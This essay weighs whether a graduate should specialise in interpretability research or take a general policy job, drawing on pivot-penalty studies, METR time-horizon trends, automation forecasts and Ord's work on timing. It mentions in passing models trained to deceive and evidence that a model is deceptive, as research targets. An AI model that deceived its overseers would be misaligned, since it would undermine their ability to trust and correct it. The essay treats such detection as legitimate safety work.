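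Even so, specialising has the well-known danger that people stick with a familiar method when a simpler one would work. In an experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same laborious method, and then got puzzles that also had a much simpler solution. Nobody who went straight on to the new puzzles found it, but over 60 per cent of a group who were warned to be careful after the first five did. Specialists on an interpretability team could easily keep improving a familiar tool after a simpler one had become available, as Google DeepMind's team thought it had done with autoencoders. The experiment suggests that a well-timed warning might help.

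The mathematicians' case differs from AI safety in some important ways. Pure mathematics doesn't require access to secret models, and new theorems don't make old ones false. The Soviet results also added to what specialists already knew, and Teodoridis and colleagues thought specialists did well partly because the new material was closely related to the old. AI research, by contrast, sometimes advances by making earlier methods useless.

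*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examined that kind of change during the deep learning revolution, when methods based on large neural networks displaced many others. Scientists who stayed close to their earlier work had less impact, a "rigidity penalty". Most scientists kept a moderate overlap with their earlier work, although impact per author kept rising as the overlap fell further. This looks like the reverse of the pivot penalty. The reason may be that the pandemic left most scientists' old subjects as worthwhile as ever, whereas deep learning made the older methods less valuable.

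### Where the important work moves

The Soviet study and the pivot penalty are consistent because they concern different kinds of change. When the frontier moved within their own field, specialists' knowledge helped them absorb the new results. But researchers had to move to another field when the important work was there, as in the pandemic, and much of what they knew was no longer useful. Specialising is therefore a good response to fast change within a field, but a risky one if the most important work may shift to a different field.

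AI safety has had both kinds of change. Interpretability has changed methods several times, mostly within the field, and people who could already read and alter a model's activations were well placed to try each new approach. Anyone who kept defending the previous method risked the rigidity penalty, but a specialist can avoid it by committing to the problem rather than the tool. MIRI's turn from mathematics to policy was much closer to a large pivot. A theorist who followed it would have had to leave behind most of the literature she knew.

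For a graduate entering technical research now, the important work seems to shift within the field more often than out of it, which favours specialising. How much weight she should give to the rarer shift depends on how much less useful it would make her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialising in interpretability makes her 20 per cent more useful than a less specialised researcher if the important work stays in the field, and 50 per cent less useful if it moves to governance. Specialising is then the better choice unless she thinks the chance of such a move is above two in seven. If technical training gave her a good route into governance, so that she was only 20 per cent less useful after the move, specialising would be better unless that chance was above one half.

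The pivot penalty also applies to the graduate if she takes the policy job. If she spends two years writing advice for ministers and then decides that interpretability is the top priority after all, she has to move just as far in the other direction. She would be new to the research literature, and the evidence from Hill and colleagues suggests that work so far from what she had done before would tend to suffer. Nothing in their work shows that generalists move smoothly into whatever comes next, although people who recommend general skills often assume this when they compare generalists with specialists who have to start again.

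### Getting a job and becoming good at it

Todd said in his 2026 interview that people can enter some AI safety roles in a couple of months, but becoming as good as the people who already do the job can take much longer. If both took two months, the pivot penalty would hardly matter and the graduate should take whichever job looks better today. An experienced recruiter might join a safety organisation in two months and be fully useful almost at once, because the work is nearly the same. But a civil servant who finds a junior research post in two months may still need years to produce research as good as her colleagues'.

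Todd's qualification, "some roles", matters because competition for places is strong. Only about 5 per cent of applicants to the summer 2026 MATS fellowship took up a place. A short programme can be a quick way into the field for those who get in, but everyone else has to apply again or find another route. That adds to the time it takes to switch, and stories about people who switched quickly leave it out.

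The number of former fellows now working in AI safety wouldn't show how much a fellowship had helped them either, because MATS chooses people who already look promising, and many of them might have found jobs without it. It would be fairer to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If most of those applicants were doing similar work two years later, the fellowship would have saved fellows little time, but if most had given up, it would have been an important route into the field.

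*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people applying for a PhD in a new discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions, even before they have built much of a reputation anywhere. A reference from somebody who publishes in the new discipline appeared to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Those admitted were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to do exceptionally successful research.

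A reference could help because it gives the admissions panel accurate information about the applicant, or simply because the panel trusts the person who wrote it. Either way, it helps her get in but doesn't teach her the subject. A fellowship that pairs newcomers with established mentors offers the same kind of connection and some of the teaching. If the graduate takes the policy job, she could keep open a route back to research by doing a small project with an interpretability researcher who would later vouch for her. That might take a few weekends, and she could do it without giving up anything in the policy unit.

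AI tools may also have made it easier to enter an unfamiliar subject since these data on the pivot penalty ended. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that senior authors moved further from their past work in 2025 than in 2022 (their average pivot rose from 0.223 to 0.256), while junior authors' moves stayed about the same size. Perhaps senior scientists knew enough to check a model's output about a new field. But larger moves aren't necessarily more successful, and the change may have other causes.

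### Whether general skills make switching cheaper

In the ten-year model, general skills helped only because they made a later switch easier. For most skills that career advisers call general, people have assumed this benefit more often than measured it.

Hill and colleagues tested several things that might have made pivoting easier, including career stage, productivity, larger teams, new co-authors and funding. Allowing for all of them together reduced the penalty only slightly. They didn't test breadth of earlier training. Studies of people who explore many fields come closer to testing this, but they measure overall success, not how quickly people become useful after a particular move. Unusually quick learners may also explore more because switching is easy for them, in which case their success would be no evidence that broad experience makes switching easier for anyone else.

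Some of the most direct evidence comes from Mattsson and Shibayama (2025). In *Shaping scientific careers*, they surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists about how they divided their time between topics during their PhDs and early research posts, and examined what they published in the fifteen years after the PhD. Those who spent a moderate amount of time on their first topic produced the most novel work. Those who left it very early had learned less, and those who stayed too long seemed to get stuck. The results fit the idea that scientists keep general creative skills when they change topic. If so, they gained those skills by working seriously on one subject, which the graduate could do on the interpretability team.

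None of this research covers management, policy work or operations. Those skills very plausibly transfer well, since hiring a good engineer or getting two departments to agree involves much the same work whichever AI problem is most urgent. A manager who changes cause may not need to change much about how she works. General skills are much less certain to help someone who plans to use them as preparation for a technical specialism, because she would still have to learn the specialism.

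AI safety organisations could test this with their own staff. They could record each new employee's previous work and how many months passed before a supervisor judged that person's work to be as good as that of colleagues already in the same role. They could then compare former managers, civil servants and researchers within each role to see who became useful fastest. They would need to allow for having hired only the applicants they expected to do well, but records of even a few dozen careers would give the graduate a better basis for her decision than the model's one-year and three-year figures.

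## How much time is left, and which skills will keep their value

A specialist who spends three years retraining gains nothing from it if AI systems can do her new job within two years. The speed at which AI companies automate research therefore limits how long the graduate can use a skill. Automation also makes some skills less valuable well before they become unusable.

### How far automation has gone

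METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held for two more years, when the graduate would be finishing whichever job she had taken, the longest time horizon would be about 2,700 hours, or almost a year and a half of full-time work.

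The trend is fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at this rate of doubling, that would shift the date of any milestone by only about four months.

It is less clear how far the trend carries over to ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks are self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and that the human times come from people new to the project. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained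 models). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's tests with the length of real tasks that agents handle inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

An error by a factor of 33 is only five doublings. If agents improved as fast at real work as on METR's tests, the gap would delay automation by about 18 months. Naam's more important finding is that agents improved much more slowly than that at OpenAI between June and October, so the delay was growing, though this evidence covers only four months at one company.

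Other evidence from inside the companies points to rapid change. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February.

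METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

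Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling implies for individual researchers. Models improve because of better algorithms and more computing power for training. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must have more than doubled for overall progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the increase at two to three times. It would be exactly three if algorithms had previously accounted for half of the progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, a threefold gain requires nine times as much labour, because three is the square root of nine. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour, though it is very uncertain. Anthropic's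 staff informally estimate twelve times.

A safety researcher with access to the same internal models might get a similar boost, while one outside the company would have only the models it had released. The graduate should ask which models the interpretability team can use.

Some people at the leading companies expect full automation soon. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Todd. In November, Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate of 65 per cent for "minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, the news site Digg reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. All three companies benefit when investors believe such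 forecasts, but their staff also see models that nobody else has seen. If Clark is right, AI systems will probably be able to do AI research by the time the graduate has finished two years in either job.

### Aiming later than the shortest scenario

Todd described three scenarios in the interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded on 7 May 2026. In the fast one, which people at the leading companies expect, those companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and more general systems follow by about 2030. In the medium one, bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power push the automated researcher into the early 2030s. In the slow one, current methods stop working well, further scaling becomes too expensive and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

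Todd concluded that people should generally aim somewhat later than the fast scenario, because their ability to help grows over time while extra help makes less difference. Some people think everyone should plan for the fast scenario. The world would be least prepared for it, so each person's help would count for most, and anyone who turned out to be wrong could usually do something else afterwards. Todd countered that many people can do very little in that scenario. A student who has just started university might not have graduated by 2029, but after ten years of working her way up in government, she might be able to help ten or even a hundred times as much.

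A person's impact is her ability multiplied by the leverage of her help, so the best year to aim for is the one in which that product is highest. If leverage falls by 20 per cent a year, aiming a year later is worthwhile only while her ability is growing by more than 25 per cent a year, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. He suggested aiming for the year in which the curves for ability and leverage cross, but that isn't quite right, because where they cross depends on the units.

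The table gives invented figures for a student and for a senior official who already works on AI.

| Years until AI can do AI research | Leverage | Student's ability | Student's impact | Official's ability | Official's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.9 | 22 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 7 | 2.9 | 24 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 10 | 2.6 | 25 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 12 | 2.0 | 26 | 4.4 |

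The student would have the most impact if AI took about four years to arrive. The official should use her influence now, but only because she has little left to learn. A senior official in the pensions department, by contrast, might double her usefulness to AI policy by studying the subject for a year, in which case she should probably do that first.

The student also has to allow for how likely each scenario is. If there is a 60 per cent chance that she has two years and a 40 per cent chance that she has four, and preparing for one is no use in the other, her expected impact is about 1.15 whichever she prepares for. A forecast like Clark's would therefore remove almost all of her reason to prepare for the four-year scenario instead.

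### Sprinting or investing

In 2026 a first-year university student posted a similar calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student compared sprinting into technical safety research with investing in foundations by staying at university and perhaps helping to build the field. If timelines are short, sprinting yields 5 units of impact and investing yields none. If timelines are medium, sprinting yields 2, because the sprinter has used up her savings without learning the foundations, and investing yields 50.

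At even odds, sprinting averages 3.5 and investing 25. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the two are equal when

5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 48/53, or about 91 per cent. The student thought nobody should be that confident about something so uncertain, so they favoured investing. They said the numbers were invented and invited readers to substitute their own.

The result depends heavily on the 50.

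| Value of investing if timelines are medium | Sprinting wins if the chance of short timelines is above |
|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | 38% |

A value of 50 means that an investor ends up 25 times as useful as someone who sprinted. Todd's range of 10 to 100 does not clearly support this, because he was comparing a new graduate with someone who had spent ten years in government, and the medium scenario allows only about half that time. Ngo's guess that a few years elsewhere could make someone ten times as valuable would give 20 units and a threshold of 78 per cent. With 10 units, someone who accepted Clark's 60 per cent would just about invest and someone who applied Legg's 65 per cent to the same question would sprint, so neither choice would require unusual confidence.

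The 2 is also doubtful, because people who start early learn on the job. If sprinting yields 5 in both cases and investing yields 10, the threshold is 50 per cent. But several more decades, as in Todd's slow scenario, would favour the investor, because she would have much longer to use her foundations.

One reader of the post objected that it treated people as if they could learn anything equally well. In the reader's experience, the people who achieved most were drawn to their subject and hadn't chosen it strategically. If so, a student who chooses a field only because it comes out best in the calculation is unlikely to get close to 50.

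The graduate faces an easier choice than the student did. The interpretability team would pay her, supervise her and teach her the foundations, so she could contribute within two years and still be much better prepared for the medium scenario than a sprinter working alone. In the policy unit, she would probably have little influence if AI research were automated by the end of 2028, but she might be senior enough to have some if it took until 2033.

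### Work that must happen in order

Even if the graduate has enough time to train, the field may need some work to start now. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord set out which kinds of work are worth more early and which are worth more late. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential.

Ord's main reason for delay was that people can't see distant problems clearly. Someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safer may find that another part of the problem was more important, that policy mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

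Other work is worth more if people do it early. Changing a movement's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and people who improve their skills early have longer to use them. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Building up money, political influence and supporters depends less on predicting future priorities, because people can apply these resources to whatever turns out to matter. He therefore suggested that career advice might shift over the coming decades from building the movement, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work.

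This argument for learning general skills first assumed plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, and concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. It would still be early on that timeline, but if Clark and Legg are right, the field has reached the specialist stage of Ord's sequence more than a decade sooner than he expected, and his reasoning now favours the interpretability job.

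Near-sightedness is also less of a problem than it was. In 2014 researchers had to guess what kind of system they would need to make safe, whereas the graduate could test her ideas on a model that millions of people use. But researchers today can still work on the wrong thing, as the history of sparse autoencoders shows.

Ord gave one more reason to start early, which he called serial depth. Some research has to happen in stages, just as builders can't begin the second storey of a skyscraper until the first is standing. He was less sure of this than of his other points, partly because the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

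A couple of years hardly matter if 25 are left, but they could take up all the remaining time if only two or three are. Suppose interpretability needs three stages of a year each before it reduces any risk. First, researchers find a reliable method. Next, they test it on models that other people have trained to deceive. Finally, a company agrees to let the results decide whether it releases a model. Hiring more people won't let the second stage start before the first has finished. If the field began in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2029, a year after Clark's forecast period ends. AI might halve the time needed for the first two stages, but probably not for the negotiations in the third, so the sequence would still take two years.

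The need to do some work in sequence is mainly a reason for the field to have some specialists working already. If others have completed the first two stages, the graduate could join for the third, where experience in government or management might be more useful than another year of research.

Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people trying to influence the transition should plan together for a wide range of dates. The field could therefore spread its people across dates as well as research agendas, with some preparing for a transition in 2028 and others for one in 2035.

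### What happened to software engineering

Software engineering was one of the nine aptitudes Karnofsky listed in 2021. It must have looked like a safe general skill, because almost every cause and most of the economy needed programmers. It has since changed faster than any other skill on the list.

Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated how fast it is improving. In January 2026, the longest time horizon of any model on software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra's central forecast was that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March another model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

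Engineers still have plenty to do. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–24. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output need not have grown as much. Kwa (2026), of METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved, provided the code was as good as before.

Suppose an engineer used to spend 80 per cent of her week writing code and the rest deciding what to build and checking the result. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, the same work takes 28 per cent of a week. Deciding and checking now take up most of that time, so the skills worth having are different:

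| Improvement | Extra output before AI | Extra output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code twice as fast | 67% | 17% |
| Decides and checks twice as fast | 11% | 56% |

This fits what Todd has heard from engineers, who said they were busier than before because each now managed about ten AI agents. They couldn't review code as fast as the agents produced it, so skill at reviewing code had become more valuable.

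How long that lasts depends on when AI can do the reviewing too. Partial automation can make a skill more valuable for a while, even if complete automation later makes it nearly worthless. Todd gave the example of cash machines, which roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It fell only after customers could bank online instead of visiting a branch. Todd also warned that partial automation can become complete suddenly. If AI can do 0.5 per cent of a job and that share grows eightfold each year, it reaches 4 per cent after one year, 32 per cent after two and the whole job after three.

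Software engineering shows that a general skill can lose value in every field at once. Programmers who could move between AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global health were protected if any one of those causes became less important, but not if AI could write code equally well for all of them. Most arguments for general skills cover only changes in priorities and leave out this risk of automation.

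People who learned to program in 2021 still benefit from it, because engineers who have written little code will probably struggle to spot mistakes in code written by an AI agent. Todd thinks many organisations will employ fewer junior staff and more people who manage agents. This would be harder on beginners, who may get fewer chances to learn the judgement that managing agents requires.

### Skills that gain value

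In the interview, Todd gave four criteria for skills that AI is likely to make more valuable:

- AI finds it hard to take over the last part of the work.
- The skill makes AI more useful, as code review does.
- People would want much more of what the skill produces if it became cheaper. They would buy more software and healthcare, but most need their accounts done only once a year.
- Other people take a long time to learn it. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have had large pay rises, whereas waiters at expensive restaurants could soon face competition even if no machine can replace them.

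He added that people should start with what a skill is worth today and then ask whether that value will rise or fall. So he wouldn't tell a student who could become a consultant to train as a plumber, because plumbers' pay might take many years to catch up. These criteria are partly about wages, and the graduate cares more about reducing risk. But how long a skill takes to learn still matters to her, because she adds little by having a skill that anyone can pick up in a month.

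Management does fairly well on all four. Somebody has to decide what a team of people and agents should work on, and good managers take years to develop. Routine drafting in a policy unit does badly, because AI can already write a passable briefing. Knowing which proposal two rival departments will accept should stay valuable for longer, because it depends on relationships and unwritten information. Within interpretability, running a standard analysis will probably lose value sooner than deciding what evidence would show that a model is deceptive.

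METR's November tests included some work of this last kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but this is harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to see that a choice was good.

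Judgement may also lose its value. METR's staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas the best models a year earlier were clearly below it. Another improvement of that size could come before the graduate finishes her first job. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. Companies or governments may insist that people keep doing some of those tasks even after AI could do them well. Skills that help someone hold a company to account could therefore stay valuable for longer than skills that are valuable only because AI hasn't learned them yet.

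Todd thought that learning quickly, changing path and coping with the strain would become more valuable as change sped up. This is plausible but hard for the graduate to act on, because neither employer offers training in these skills and few people know how good they are at them until they have to change.

### What safety organisations lack

A skill can be hard to automate and still be common among applicants, so the graduate also needs to know which skills employers lack. Todd said in May that 80,000 Hours had surveyed organisations it considered impactful, and that many named operations as one of their biggest shortages. They wanted people to manage staff, hire, keep accounts and find offices. Communications was another large gap, and there was still a huge need for people in policy and government. He also mentioned lawyers, economists, historians and engineers who could work on biosecurity.

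Most of these are general skills that people can bring from almost any industry. The graduate's policy job would teach her two of them, management and government, and give her practice writing for non-specialists.

Technical staff are scarce too. METR told Todd that it had about 30 excellent projects but enough people for only one or two in the next quarter. It needs money for computing power, as well as researchers and engineers who could earn huge salaries at AI companies. A good operations manager could help METR hire them but couldn't run the experiments.

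Surveys of employers are an uncertain guide to which skills will keep their value. An organisation that reports a shortage of managers may still reject nearly all of its hundreds of applicants, because it needs unusually good managers who understand its work. 80,000 Hours has also trusted employers' answers too much before, when it asked them how much less they would value help that came later. A shortage that exists today may be gone by 2029, because other people acted on the same advice or because AI agents took over much of the accounting and recruitment.

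The graduate could ask both employers which jobs they failed to fill last year and what the rejected applicants lacked. If the interpretability team can find researchers but nobody to manage them, she might join as a researcher and start managing sooner than she expected.

### Whether AI makes late specialisation cheaper

AI may also shorten training. Todd suggested that a nurse with an AI assistant might do work that now requires a doctor, because the assistant would supply knowledge that takes a doctor ten years to learn. Similarly, London taxi drivers once had to memorise the city's streets, but ride-sharing apps made it much easier to become a driver. About three times as many people now work as drivers, for roughly 20 per cent less pay. If an AI tutor could make interpretability quicker to learn, people could wait to see which research agenda mattered before training in it.

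In the ten-year model, faster retraining with AI doesn't necessarily favour general skills. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two retraining times, so it stays at one third if AI halves both. The graduate loses less by choosing wrongly, because any mistake takes half as long to correct. If AI helps the displaced specialist more, cutting her retraining from three years to one while the generalist's falls from one year to six months, the threshold rises to one half and specialising early looks better. General skills gain only if AI cuts the generalist's retraining time by a larger proportion than the displaced specialist's.

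It isn't obvious whether generalists or specialists would benefit more from AI assistants. Generalists have more to learn, so a tutor could save them more time. But specialists know what good research looks like and may notice sooner when an assistant is wrong. That would fit with senior scientists, but not junior ones, having made larger pivots since 2022.

An AI assistant that lets newcomers do a job may also be close to doing it without them. The nurse keeps her job because patients need someone to examine and reassure them, but an interpretability researcher who relies on AI for the methods, code and interpretation of results has much less to contribute. People who specialise late would probably be most useful if they brought something else the team lacked, such as knowledge of what a regulator would accept as proof that a model was safe.

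Before she accepts either offer, the graduate could test some of this by spending a week trying to reproduce a published interpretability result with an AI assistant, then asking the team to look for mistakes. If she had already caught most of them herself, she could take the policy job knowing that she might be able to return to research fairly quickly. If the team found serious errors that she and the assistant had missed, she would know that she still had a lot to learn from working with them.
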